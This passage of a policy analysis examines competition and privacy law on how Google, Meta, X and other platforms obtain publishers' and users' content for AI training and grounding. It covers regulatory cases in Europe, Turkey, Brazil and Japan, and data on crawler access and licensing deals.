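German and French authorities reached opposite results in earlier disputes over snippets, when they considered whether Google could make publishers choose between letting it use their content for free and accepting a poorer listing.

On 1 August 2013 Germany gave press publishers a right to stop search engines from using their articles, except for individual words or very short extracts. VG Media, a society that collected royalties for publishers, complained about Google's response to the new right. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, declined to open a case. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said in *Complaint by VG Media not sufficient* that the complaint did not give grounds for an initial suspicion.

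VG Media also sued Google in the summer of 2014. Google then announced that it would show reduced listings for the sites VG Media represented unless the publishers let it use their work for free. Axel Springer gave in during this dispute.

In September 2015 the Bundeskartellamt again decided not to act. Google had argued that it risked being sued if it kept showing snippets without permission, according to Techdirt's *German Competition Authority Decides To Take No Action* (2015). According to Communia (2015), a group that campaigns for looser copyright rules, the authority's view was that even a dominant search engine may decline to buy a licence and show results without snippets. The authority added that removing a publisher's site from the results altogether "could be an infringement of competition law".

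Digiday's *‘Abuse of market power’* reports that judges in Berlin rejected the publishers' case and described Google's business model as a win for everyone involved. Some accounts wrongly attribute this reasoning to the German authority, saying it approved the arrangement because both sides benefited.

In 2019 the EU adopted a copyright directive that gave press publishers a similar right in every member state, and France was the first to put it into national law. Google again said it would display protected content only if publishers let it do so for free, and most agreed. In April 2020 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, judged this likely to be an abuse. It considered that publishers could not do without the visibility they would lose in a reduced listing, so they had no real choice but to forgo payment. As an interim measure, it ordered Google to negotiate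 in good faith with publishers and news agencies that asked for payment.

The Paris Court of Appeal largely upheld the order. According to ICLE, the ruling meant that the new right did not itself guarantee payment, but publishers were entitled to meaningful negotiations in which they could seek it. The Autorité fined Google €500 million in 2021 for failing to comply with the order. In June 2022 it accepted Google's commitments to make payment offers, give publishers the information needed to assess the offers, and keep the talks from affecting how publishers' content appeared in Search.

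Google made the same demand in Germany and France, and the outcomes differed largely because the two authorities asked different questions, both of them valid. The German authority asked whether a dominant firm must buy a licence it does not want, and understandably answered no. The French authority asked whether publishers could realistically refuse to grant a licence for free.

Google also had a stronger justification in Germany. It was unclear how many words a search engine could show without a licence, and VG Media was already suing, so cutting the text was a sensible way to limit the risk. The French legislature had given publishers the right so that they could negotiate payment, and had listed factors for working out the amount. Google's uniform price of zero would have left the law with no effect.

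The two cases also differ procedurally. The German authority decided that it had no reason to proceed, while the French one decided that an abuse was likely and the matter urgent. Neither made a final finding on whether Google had broken the law, which weakens both cases as precedents.

For AI answers, the French reasoning seems the better guide. The Berlin judges' view depended on snippets sending readers to publishers, and an AI Overview sends fewer. The German justification, that Google was withdrawing text to protect itself from lawsuits, also fits less well, because with AI Overviews Google wanted to use more of the text than before.

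The Autorité has already applied its approach to AI once, in March 2024, when it fined Google €250 million for breaking its commitments, partly over its chatbot Bard. ICLE notes that Google had not told publishers it was using their content for Bard. Until Google-Extended appeared in September 2023, Google also gave them no way to refuse without affecting how their content appeared in its other services. The decision is the closest a European authority has come to condemning the coupling itself, but it rested on Google's breach of commitments made in France, so the Commission cannot simply copy the result.

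French daily newspapers returned to the Autorité in August 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, connects their complaint with a July order requiring Meta to negotiate with publishers. However, the newspapers face an obstacle that did not exist in 2020, because national authorities in the EU lose the power to apply EU competition law to conduct once the Commission opens a case on it. The Autorité may therefore have to rely on Google's existing commitments, which it has argued can cover new disputes over AI.

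### Turkey, Brazil and Japan

Turkey has gone further than the Commission. Its Competition Board adopted interim measures against Google on 8 October 2026 and announced them on 2 November, together with a full investigation of AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), a preliminary inquiry that began in August had looked at lost traffic, unfair terms in Google's agreements with news publishers, discrimination between publishers, and whether the features shut out publishers, other creators or competing chatbots.

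In Turkey, Google must now treat news publishers without discrimination, offer them terms that reflect the economic value of their content, and let them decide on its use in AI without losing visibility or indexing elsewhere on Google. Antitrust Intelligence's *Turkish Regulatory Pressure Mounts Over Google's AI Features* (2026) says the Turkish Competition Board acted on strong initial signs of both exclusion and exploitation.

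The Turkish measures resemble the UK order in separating AI use from search, but they protect only news publishers, whereas the UK order covers any website. They are also stricter about payment, which the UK order does not require. The announcement gives no deadline, no technical method and no way for Google to calculate an article's economic value. Google's Search Console setting may already meet the demand for a free choice about AI answers, but it does not address the demand for terms that reflect value.

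Brazil's authority, CADE, began examining Google's use of news in 2019 and dropped the matter in 2024 for lack of evidence. ICLE points out that CADE's economists had found that Google sent publishers more traffic than it took from them and had no incentive to exclude rivals. In April 2026 CADE decided to open a formal process that also covers AI summaries. It described the possible offence as exploitative abuse, Cousins reports, and can now issue subpoenas and impose fines. Google said the decision reflected a "misunderstanding" of its products.

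CADE's two inquiries concern different products, so its change of direction need not be the contradiction that ICLE describes. The earlier findings were about snippets that led readers to articles, and they do not establish whether summaries that answer the reader's question have the same effect. CADE will still need new traffic evidence on the summaries.

Japan's Fair Trade Commission has so far taken a milder step. In December 2025, it began a follow-up to its 2023 study of online news distribution, citing concern that AI search services may use articles without permission. A market study can lead to enforcement, but it involves no accusation that anyone has broken the law.

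### Is this a copyright dispute in disguise?

ICLE's main objection to these cases is that regulators are using competition law to answer a copyright question. No EU court has definitively settled when training a model or grounding an answer requires a licence. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rights holder has opted out. The Commission considers that this exception covers commercial AI training. It is less clear whether the exception covers grounding, or whether the press publishers' right covers a summary that uses an article's facts but few of its words.

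The Court of Justice is considering some of these points in *Like Company v. Google Ireland*, in which a Hungarian court asked whether Gemini infringed a press publisher's rights when its answers partly matched text on the publisher's site. ICLE argues that if the Court of Justice decides such answers need no licence, an authority that had already made Google pay would have invented a right that the copyright legislation does not contain.

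The standard reply is that the two bodies of law apply different tests. The Court of Justice held in *AstraZeneca* (2012) that whether conduct is an abuse does not depend on whether it complies with other legal rules, and added that most abuses are lawful under other branches of law. AstraZeneca, a drug company, had among other things withdrawn its own marketing authorisations for a medicine to delay cheaper copies. Any company may normally withdraw its authorisations, but the court found it abusive for a dominant company to do so to keep competitors out.

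The reply is strongest where copyright already gives publishers a choice. Under the 2019 directive, a newspaper can reserve its articles from commercial text and data mining. That right is of little use if the newspaper has to leave the dominant search engine to make the reservation work. An order to separate search access from text and data mining lets the newspaper exercise the right. Such an order does not decide whether Google needs a licence, so Google can still argue that it does not, and the newspaper can still sue.

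Orders about payment are harder to defend in this way. A requirement that terms reflect the economic value of content, as in Turkey, assumes there is something to pay for. That may be reasonable for text protected by copyright, but a dominant search engine would also have to pay for facts, and for extracts too short to be protected, that every other developer may use for free. According to ICLE, the Court of Justice drew a similar line when it upheld Italy's bargaining rules for news. Those rules apply only when a platform uses press publications in a legally relevant way, and they do not create a general duty to negotiate or pay.

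Germany's later review of Google News Showcase, a product for which Google licenses news, shows that a competition authority can protect publishers' ability to bargain and leave the price to a body that specialises in copyright. The Bundeskartellamt left the amount that Google should pay to the arbitration board of the patent office, according to a press release on PresseBox from Corint Media, VG Media's successor. The same board had proposed that Microsoft pay Corint's publishers €800,000 a year for a search engine with 4% to 5% of the German market. Scaled up to Google's share of more than 90%, that would come to at least €14 million. Google had offered €3.2 million. Corint was a party to the dispute and chose a comparison that suited its case, and a payment need not rise in line with market share.

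## How do platforms obtain AI training data from their own users?

A social network already holds its users' posts, so a user who objects to AI training can't use robots.txt or a firewall to stop it, as a newspaper can to shut out a crawler. The company gets its permission from the terms and privacy policy that people accept when they open an account, and it can change both later. A photographer with 20,000 followers on Instagram who dislikes a change has to find an opt-out, if there is one, or give up the account and its followers.

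### What each service uses

The last column of the table concerns rival AI developers, whose access usually depends on the platform and not on the user.

| Service | Data used for training | Default | How to refuse | May outside developers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Adults' public posts, photos and comments; conversations with Meta's AI | Used | Objection form in the EU and UK; elsewhere, make posts private | Meta's terms forbid automated collection, though a US ruling limits their reach |
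| X | Public posts; conversations with its Grok chatbot | Used | Account setting | Not through X's data feed, for training large general models |
| LinkedIn | Profile details and posts | Used | Account setting | LinkedIn's terms forbid scraping |
| YouTube | Uploaded videos | Used by Google, closed to others | No setting for Google's own training | Only if the creator allows it |
| Gmail and Google Photos | Google says it does not train its general Gemini models on the inbox or photo library | Not used | Not needed for the stored content | Only apps the user authorises, with limits on training |

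Meta offers Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their posts in AI training. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, could not find the form from the United States. It appeared when she used a connection that seemed to come from London, but Meta's site still rejected her American account. An American can keep posts out of the training data by making them private, but a photographer who finds customers through Instagram cannot do that and stay in business.

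An objection also covers less than most people would expect. Pesch (2025) points out in *AI hot mess* that an objection applies only to future training, and that Meta reserves the right to train on an objector's personal data when it appears in someone else's public post. People without an account can't object at all. Meta excludes private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, so one member can in effect decide for everyone in the chat.

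Users have few ways to check whether an objection worked. Norway's data protection authority says that people can opt out but that it is almost impossible to be certain, according to Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026). The same uncertainty can help a company in court. In a proposed class action in Illinois over the use of facial data from Facebook and Instagram, Meta has argued that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their particular photos, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*.

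X added AI training to its terms in November 2024, after months of using posts to train Grok. It also reserved the right to let outside "collaborators" train on users' posts unless the user refuses. Since June 2025, X has barred developers who collect posts through its data feed from training large general models on them. X can therefore keep its posts from competitors and still sell access to companies it chooses.

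Gmail and Photos are exceptions to this pattern. In November 2025, after false reports that it did, Google said it does not use Gmail content to train Gemini. It has also said it does not use people's personal data in Photos to train generative models outside that product. The boundary is less clear when someone asks Gemini about their own email, because Google may train on the question and on the answer, which can repeat what the email said.

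### YouTube's two permissions

YouTube creators cannot refuse to let Google train AI on their videos, as critics often point out, but YouTube excludes outside developers by default. Since December 2024, creators have been able to turn on a setting that permits training by all outside companies or only those they choose. Everyone else with rights in the video must permit it too. The setting doesn't lift YouTube's ban on scraping, so a developer with the creator's permission may still have trouble getting the file from YouTube.

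Creators have no such setting for Google's own training. They must allow it to upload, a condition the European Commission is investigating. They can choose whether Google's competitors may train on a video, but can keep it from Google only by not putting it on YouTube. That is about as impractical for a full-time creator as leaving Google Search is for a newspaper.

### When an account opens a website

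In October 2026 Meta announced new commercial terms that would have let it crawl websites associated with business accounts and use their content to develop and train its products. The terms would have extended the permission attached to an account to material outside Meta's platforms. According to News Wire's *Meta shelves business terms that would crawl NZ firms' websites* (2026), they covered anyone managing a Facebook Page, so they would have applied to a café that had a Page but did not advertise.

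Publishers can block Meta's training crawler without losing a search listing. Under Meta's new business terms, however, a newspaper would have had to weigh refusing AI training against keeping its Facebook Page. Heer (2026), in *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, saw no way to opt out short of deleting the account, and suggested that written permission would protect Meta if American courts decided that AI training was not fair use. That protection seems a likely motive for the terms.

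Meta then moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November, removed the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products. ABC News' *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026) attributes the delay to a backlash from media companies and supporters of the open web. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that Meta postponed the terms indefinitely on 5 November.

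Advertisers gained less from this pause than other businesses did. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that the advertising terms already in force let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training. A newspaper that promotes its subscriptions on Instagram may therefore have given the permission that other publishers successfully opposed in November.

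### Tying privacy policies

Terms like these can affect competition as well as privacy. *Data-Driven Envelopment with Privacy-Policy Tying* (Condorelli and Padilla, 2024) describes how a dominant firm can protect its monopoly by entering a neighbouring market that has the same customers. The firm offers the second service only to people who accept a privacy policy that lets it pool their data from every source. Customers can still take just one product, unlike in a conventional tie, but each product comes with the same condition about data.

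Suppose a dominant social network starts offering photo storage, which costs 4 a year per user to run. An independent storage company charges 5 and makes a profit of 1. The network gives storage away to anyone who accepts its single privacy policy, and uses the photos to choose adverts on the network that bring in an extra 6 per user. It therefore makes 2 per user from free storage. The storage company has no network on which to show adverts, so it cannot earn the extra 6 and loses its customers.

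By now the network has won the second market. *Harnessing Platform Envelopment Through Privacy Policy Tying* (Padilla and Condorelli, 2019) had already analysed how combined data can fund services there. The 2024 paper adds that the data also protects the first market. A company starting a rival social network would now face an incumbent whose advertising draws on everyone's photos. The storage company, which might have used its own customers and their data to become that rival, is gone.

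The theory applies only if the two services share most of their customers, data from the second is valuable in the first, rivals cannot get equally useful data elsewhere, and enough users accept the policy. If users could refuse the pooling and keep the free storage, the network would earn nothing extra from those who refused and lose 4 on each.

Meta's AI assistant fits this theory better than Meta's use of posts to train AI models. The assistant is free, and since December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with it to choose the adverts and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea. Data from a newer service therefore strengthens a business that Meta already leads. When Meta trains a model on Facebook posts, it instead uses data from the network it dominates to compete in an AI market where it has strong competitors. That could still hurt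 those competitors, but only if the posts make Meta's models noticeably better.

### Consent given to a dominant firm

Germany's Bundeskartellamt acted against this kind of pooling before generative AI made posts valuable as training data. In 2019 it prohibited Facebook from combining people's data across its services and outside websites without their consent. PPC Land's *AI training exemption saves Meta from DMA data combination penalties* contrasts this decision with later rulings on AI. Meta challenged the decision, and the German court hearing the case referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

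The Court answered in *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* on 4 July 2023. It held that a competition authority may consider whether a dominant firm has broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as long as the authority cooperates with the privacy regulators. A firm's dominance does not by itself make a user's consent invalid, but it is an important factor in deciding whether the user consented freely. The firm has to prove that they did.

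The Court also held that users must be able to refuse each use of their data that the service does not need, without giving up the service. The company may have to offer them an equivalent version without that use, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Publishers want much the same from Google. European law applied this principle to Facebook's users three years before the CMA imposed a similar rule for websites.

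The GDPR's consent rules have restrained AI training less than one might expect, because they apply only when a company relies on consent. The GDPR also lets companies process personal data for their "legitimate interests" if the processing is necessary and people's own interests do not outweigh the company's. Meta relies on this ground for AI training, so it gives Europeans a form for objecting instead of asking their permission. People who never notice the form are included by default.

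The 2023 judgment also partly supports Meta's critics. The Court held that Facebook could not rely on legitimate interests to personalise advertising without consent, and doubted that product improvement could justify such extensive processing, which users could not reasonably expect. Meta can answer that the case concerned tracking people across other websites and apps, whereas it trains mainly on posts that users chose to make public.

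### Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act requires consent for some uses of data and does not let the platforms it covers rely on legitimate interests instead. It applies to "gatekeepers", the large platform companies that the Commission has designated, including Meta for both Facebook and Instagram. Article 5(2) forbids a gatekeeper to combine personal data from one of its main platform services with personal data from another, or to "cross-use" the data in services it provides separately, unless the user has been offered a specific choice and has consented.

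In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaking Article 5(2) by making its European users either accept personalised advertising or pay a subscription. The decision did not concern AI, but if Article 5(2) also covers combining Facebook and Instagram posts in one training dataset, Meta has to ask every European user first and could expect to collect far fewer posts.

### Ireland negotiates, Cologne declines to intervene

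Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead privacy regulator for many American technology companies because their main European establishments are there. It has mostly dealt with AI training by negotiating. According to *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta told the regulator in March 2024 that it planned to train on adults' public posts, and paused the plan that June after the regulator raised concerns. The DPC then asked the board of European privacy regulators for an opinion, which set out general criteria that December. Meta then proposed a revised plan with a simpler objection form, longer notice, and measures to remove identifying details from the data.

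X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok in May 2024 but gave users an opt-out only in July. In August Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order, and X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. It made that commitment permanent in September. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully processed Europeans' posts to train Grok.

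LinkedIn approached the Data Protection Commission before it began training, as Meta had. It narrowed the data it would use and the period the data came from, and added filters for sensitive material such as trade union content. It started training on European members' data in November 2025. The *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) says that the regulator "has not approved, or found compliant" what LinkedIn is doing, and had only decided that no further action was needed at that point. These negotiations give companies no legal guarantee and users no ruling on whether the training is lawful.

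A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on users' posts, which it planned to start on 27 May 2025. The court refused on 23 May. The association argued that pooling posts from Facebook and Instagram breached Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act, but the judges read "combine" in that article as deliberately linking one person's data from one service with the same person's data from another. In their view, Meta would not do this by putting fragments of posts, with some identifying details removed, into an unstructured dataset.

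To support this reading, the judges pointed to the article's origins in the Bundeskartellamt's case about user profiles and to its exception for consent, which they thought made sense only if the data belonged to one person. They acknowledged that some German scholars disagree and that pooling data for AI exploits the very advantages of size that the article is meant to limit. They accepted that the English word "combining" could cover both meanings. Because the case was urgent, they could not ask the Commission or the Court of Justice about it.

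On the GDPR, the court accepted Meta's legitimate interest in an assistant adapted to regional customs. It found that Meta had no equally effective but less intrusive alternative, and gave weight to the posts already being public and findable through search engines. It thought users could have expected AI training only for posts made from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced. It still found that the balance of interests favoured Meta, partly because people had about six weeks to object.

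Pesch calls the reasoning on Article 5(2) fundamentally flawed. The article exists to stop gatekeepers from using accumulated data to keep competitors out, so in her view the judges should not have read it more narrowly than its wording. Two people who attended the hearing told her that the judges had said there that the plan would clearly break the article. By their account, the judges also suggested that Meta wait a few months or begin with one platform, and Meta refused. This suggests that the judges found the question closer than the judgment implies, although one of the two people was from the claimant's side and judges may change their minds after a hearing.

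The judgment also does not address the separate ban on cross-use, which the consumer association did not rely on. That ban may offer the stronger argument, and it does not require any combining of data. Meta offers its assistant as a separate app as well as inside Facebook and Instagram. Training the model behind that app on Instagram posts looks much like using data from one service in another that Meta provides separately.

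No higher court has settled the point. The law firm PwC Legal describes the ruling as groundbreaking but not conclusive. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the ruling is final for the urgent proceedings, but the parties can still bring a full case. In June 2025 a Dutch foundation asked another German court to stop the training, and that court dismissed the request in August because the foundation had waited too long. After the Cologne judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner dropped a plan to act against Meta in Germany.

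### Guidance in 2026

The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, have drafted joint guidelines on how the Digital Markets Act and the GDPR interact. The consultation on the draft drew more than 100 contributions, according to the Commission's *Commission and EDPB publish contributions to the consultation* (2026). A Commission spokesperson said in May that the final version should appear by the end of the year, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026).

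The draft does not name AI training, but it does mention "service development", which the law firm Taylor Wessing thinks arguably includes it. The firm also thinks a gatekeeper would need consent if the training combined the same person's data from two services. This reading is still compatible with the Cologne court's view that a training dataset does not combine any person's data. The two bodies have also begun joint guidance on competition law and data protection, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bodies unite to dissect overlap between competition laws, data privacy rules* (2026). That guidance could cover the 2023 judgment on dominant firms.

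### How far users resemble publishers

The photographer's position is close to the newspaper's. Each depends on a service that has no real substitute, and the company that runs it trains on their material unless they opt out. It pays most photographers and newspapers nothing. Neither can inspect the trained model or remove their material from it, and a single refusal has almost no effect.

Privacy law, at least in Europe, lets users object to AI training and keep their accounts, a right publishers lack. The European arrangement therefore depends more on defaults than on tying account access to AI training. In the United States, where Meta shows no objection form, the tie is tighter than the one Google now applies to websites. Users also face a different harm from publishers. An AI Overview can replace a visit to a newspaper's site, while people whose family photographs are used to train a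 model don't usually lose customers but risk exposure or false statements about themselves. Artists and other creators face both kinds of harm.

The GDPR protects people rather than organisations, and the Cologne court accepted that a school, a club or a company with a Facebook page could not object to AI training on that account's content. A newspaper can block Meta's crawler from its website, but it has no objection form for the articles and photographs it posts on its Facebook page.

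The comparison is weakest on harm to rivals. Publishers can also supply Google's competitors, but outside developers never had comparable access to Facebook or LinkedIn. They do have some access, since a California judge ruled in January 2024 that Meta's terms did not prohibit the data company Bright Data from collecting public posts without logging in. Meta then gave up its right to appeal (Walker, *Bright Data v Meta 2026*). But Meta shows little to logged-out visitors, and scrapers in Europe have to comply with the GDPR themselves.

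Letting Instagram users refuse AI training without penalty would not give competitors such as OpenAI any more of their posts. Those competitors would gain only to the extent that Meta lost useful training data. Opening the posts to all developers would do more for competition, but users would then have several companies training on their work instead of one.

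## Does bundled consent entrench a few frontier developers?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Critics of Google's coupling say it helps Google stay in that group and keeps other companies out. This is true only if Googlebot reaches more content than other crawlers, Google pays less for it, and the extra content improves Google's AI products enough to stop rivals from winning users. If any of these conditions fails, publishers may still have a grievance, but the coupling does not explain why so few companies lead.

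### How much more Googlebot reaches

The best-known figures come from Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, so it can count the pages each crawler copies. Search Engine Journal reports that in a sample from October and November 2025, Googlebot reached 11.6% of unique pages and OpenAI's GPTBot reached 3.6%. Palmieri and Hufnagel describe a second sample, covering two months up to January 2026, in which Googlebot reached about 8%.

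| Crawler | Share of pages reached, October–November 2025 | Googlebot's multiple in that sample | Googlebot's multiple in the second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 3.6% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Bingbot (Microsoft) | 2.6% | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 2.4% | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 2.4% | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| PerplexityBot | 0.06% | nearly 200 | 167 |

In Cloudflare's samples, Googlebot's lead over ClaudeBot shrank from 4.8 times to 1.7 times in a few months. Either crawling patterns changed quickly or the samples differ in some way Cloudflare did not explain, so a single multiple is a weak guide. On 30 January 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that Google sees 3.2 times as much of the web as OpenAI and that "Most data wins in AI" (quoted by PPC Land). His number fits the older sample, although Cloudflare published a figure of 1.76 that week. Cloudflare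 was campaigning for crawler separation, so it had a reason to prefer the larger figure.

Neither multiple measures how much content publishers withhold from Google's rivals. Few sites refuse Bingbot, because it also serves a search engine, yet it reached fewer pages than GPTBot in both samples. Apple's crawler, which also feeds search, reached about one-fifteenth as many pages as Googlebot. A crawler's reach depends heavily on how many pages its owner chooses to visit, and a company that wants to list the whole web has reason to visit far more than one collecting text for training. Google would therefore keep much of its lead even if every site could refuse AI use separately. GPTBot is also only one of OpenAI's crawlers, so counting its pages alone understates what OpenAI collects.

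Refusal rates are more relevant. SEOmator's *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (2026), a software company's analysis of Cloudflare data, found that in October 2026 sites refused 3.7% of Googlebot's requests, 15.4% of GPTBot's and 27.1% of ClaudeBot's. If all three had requested the same pages, Googlebot would have received about 1.1 times as many as GPTBot and 1.3 times as many as ClaudeBot. The true gap is probably somewhat wider, because these rates leave out pages that crawlers never request because robots.txt disallows them.

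The gap is also growing. Sites had refused only 4.9% of GPTBot's requests in July. Across all AI crawlers, refusals rose from 9.6% to 17.1% in those three months. Excluding six markets whose figures SEOmator flagged, they rose from 9.2% to 13.3%.

Cloudflare has made it easier for sites to refuse AI training, but its tools affect Google and some of its rivals differently. According to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and under 1% block search. On 15 September Cloudflare added a setting called "Disallow AI Training". When a newspaper chooses it, Cloudflare blocks the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI at its network. It lets Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot through for search and uses robots.txt to ask their owners not to train on the pages.

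The newspaper has made a single choice, to refuse AI training, but OpenAI's training crawler gets no copy of its articles, while Google gets a copy with an instruction not to train on it. If Google follows the instruction, neither company trains on the articles. Google still has them for any other purpose the newspaper has not separately refused.

### What Google and its rivals pay

Companies rarely publish the prices of their AI licences, so most of the known figures come from press reports. Everything-PR (2026), a public relations trade site, lists more than 40 publisher deals and notes that in most cases at least one party has not confirmed the terms.

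| Buyer | Seller | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News Corp | More than $250 million over five years |
| Meta | News Corp | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| Amazon | *The New York Times* | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Google | Reddit | About $60 million a year |
| Google | Selected publishers | Monthly payments, amounts not public |

The Amazon figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report, which PYMNTS's *Amazon to Pay NYT Up to $25 Million for AI Licensing* summarises.

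Google agreed in early 2024 to pay Reddit for data, although Reddit's pages were already in its search index. Quartz (2026) reports that Reddit's data contracts were then worth $203 million in total over two to three years. At $60 million a year, Google's contract would have made up well over half of that. Indexing Reddit's pages for search evidently did not give Google all it wanted from the site, whose large, constantly updated archive nobody else could supply.

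Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, report that Google has avoided paying news publishers the large lump sums that OpenAI and others pay. Its pilot pays about a hundred publishers by contribution, and Google judges whether an article has "significantly" contributed to an answer. Publishers see a monthly total in Search Console but not how Google calculated it. Critics told Digiday that the scheme looked more like legal cover than serious money.

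Google runs a separate pilot for news, which began in December 2025 with titles including *Der Spiegel*, *El País* and *The Guardian*, according to Digiday. By October 2026 it had grown to more than 400 publications, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). CNN, Axios and the *Financial Times* joined that month to license their work for AI features, BNN Bloomberg reported in *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026).

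Google expanded its payments in the same year that publishers gained a way to leave AI Overviews, which fits the view that the coupling had kept down the price it paid. Regulators were also investigating Google that year, and that alone could have persuaded it to pay.

PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026) reported in June that publishers who wanted fees for AI-written article overviews in Google News and Gemini also had to give Google broad rights over their content. This too is bundled consent, but Google offers money in return. A publisher that declines gives up the fee and keeps its search listing.

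It is harder to say how much of the price gap results from Google's power in search. Licences also protect companies from lawsuits, so those that publishers have sued, or might sue, have more reason to pay. Everything-PR's list of publishers suing AI companies includes *The New York Times*, which licenses its work to Amazon, and CNN, which has deals with Google and Meta.

The gap is probably modest. OpenAI's deal with News Corp costs about $50 million a year, and few publishers can ask for that much. Ten deals of that size would cost $500 million a year, a heavy burden for a start-up but a much lighter one for companies that spend billions a year on computing. Like Google, its rivals pay nothing for most other websites, because most sites do not block them.

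Palmieri and Hufnagel argue that Google's free access discourages other AI companies from negotiating with publishers at all. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have all negotiated deals, which counts against the strong form of this claim. But they might have paid more, or paid more publishers, if Google had been bidding too.

### Whether missing pages make a worse model

Researchers measured the loss of training data before they measured its effect on models. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari, Lee and colleagues audited about 14,000 websites whose text appears in common training datasets. They found that within a year site owners had closed off at least 5% of the text in C4, one of these datasets, and at least 28% of its most important and actively maintained sources. This showed that developers were losing access to good material, but not that their models were getting worse.

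*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compares models trained on datasets that leave out every site whose owner opted out of crawling with models trained on datasets that ignore the opt-outs. The researchers call the difference in performance the "data compliance gap". They also continued training models that had seen only permitted data, to imitate a developer that obtains copyrighted material later.

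Excluding data from sites that had opted out as of January 2025 made almost no difference to models' general knowledge. But models did worse in the specialised field of biomedicine when researchers excluded the major publishers.

The models in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. A small model can hold common facts but retains few rare ones, whether or not its training data include them, so the test may understate what a large model would lose. Site owners have also refused far more often since January 2025. But the result is the best available reason to doubt that Google's wider training data explain much of its models' general ability. It also suggests that the number of words a filter removes is a poor measure of the harm to the model, so the figure from the Google trial, that opt-outs halved one of the company's datasets, doesn't tell us how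 much worse its models would be.

Even the loss in biomedicine may not favour Google for long. If a few large publishers hold the missing material, a rival can buy it from them.

### Why grounding is different

Grounding has fewer substitutes, at least for an hour or two after a story breaks, and rivals increasingly depend on live access. Cloudflare's review of 2025 found that crawls for training outnumbered visits made for chatbot users by 32 to 1 at the peak, but the user visits grew more than fifteenfold during the year. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*, reports Prince's statement that OpenAI pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed. OpenAI would have little reason to buy them if stale copies were good enough. Google may spend less to get the same information because it already revisits sites often for search.

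Blocking can also affect rivals more than Google because of how they fetch pages. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that, from 15 September, it would by default block both training crawlers and agents on pages with advertising, for domains new to its service. Agents here are fetchers that act for a particular user, such as ChatGPT-User. A new local news site that keeps these defaults could therefore block an assistant when a reader asks it for one of the site's stories, while Google answers from the copy already in its index.

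However, under 1% of Cloudflare's sites block search crawling, so a rival that builds its own index can probably draw on nearly the same sites as Google. Its main obstacle is then the cost of copying and storing the web. Google told the CMA that a second crawler and index would be expensive even for Google, and a newcomer would have to start from nothing.

AI systems also seem able to answer from different pages. ICLE cites a 2026 study by Grossman and colleagues, who found little overlap among the sources used by Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini. If these products can answer questions from such different sources, many individual pages must be replaceable, though the overlap does not show whether the answers were equally good.

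A small gap could still matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 questions depend on a fresh page from a single outlet, and a fifth of those outlets refuse the rival but not Google. The rival would then give a worse answer to 10 questions in 1,000. Most people would never notice, but if those 10 are about breaking news, and people choose an assistant partly for news, the rival could lose many of its most frequent users.

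The Search Console setting is a partial test of how much the coupling contributed. Liu found that almost no large sites used it to opt out, so Google has nearly the same material for grounding as before, and most of it is still free. The coupling may have helped set the price at zero, but Google's coverage no longer seems to depend on it.

### Developers with platform data and without it

OpenAI and Anthropic became frontier developers without owning a search engine or a social network, which should not have been possible if access to a dominant platform's data were essential. ICLE takes the growth of ChatGPT and Claude as evidence that AI lets new companies challenge established ones.

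The success of OpenAI and Anthropic is weaker evidence that companies starting now can compete. Both gathered much of their early training text before many site owners began refusing access. They have since gained a kind of platform data of their own from people's conversations with their assistants.

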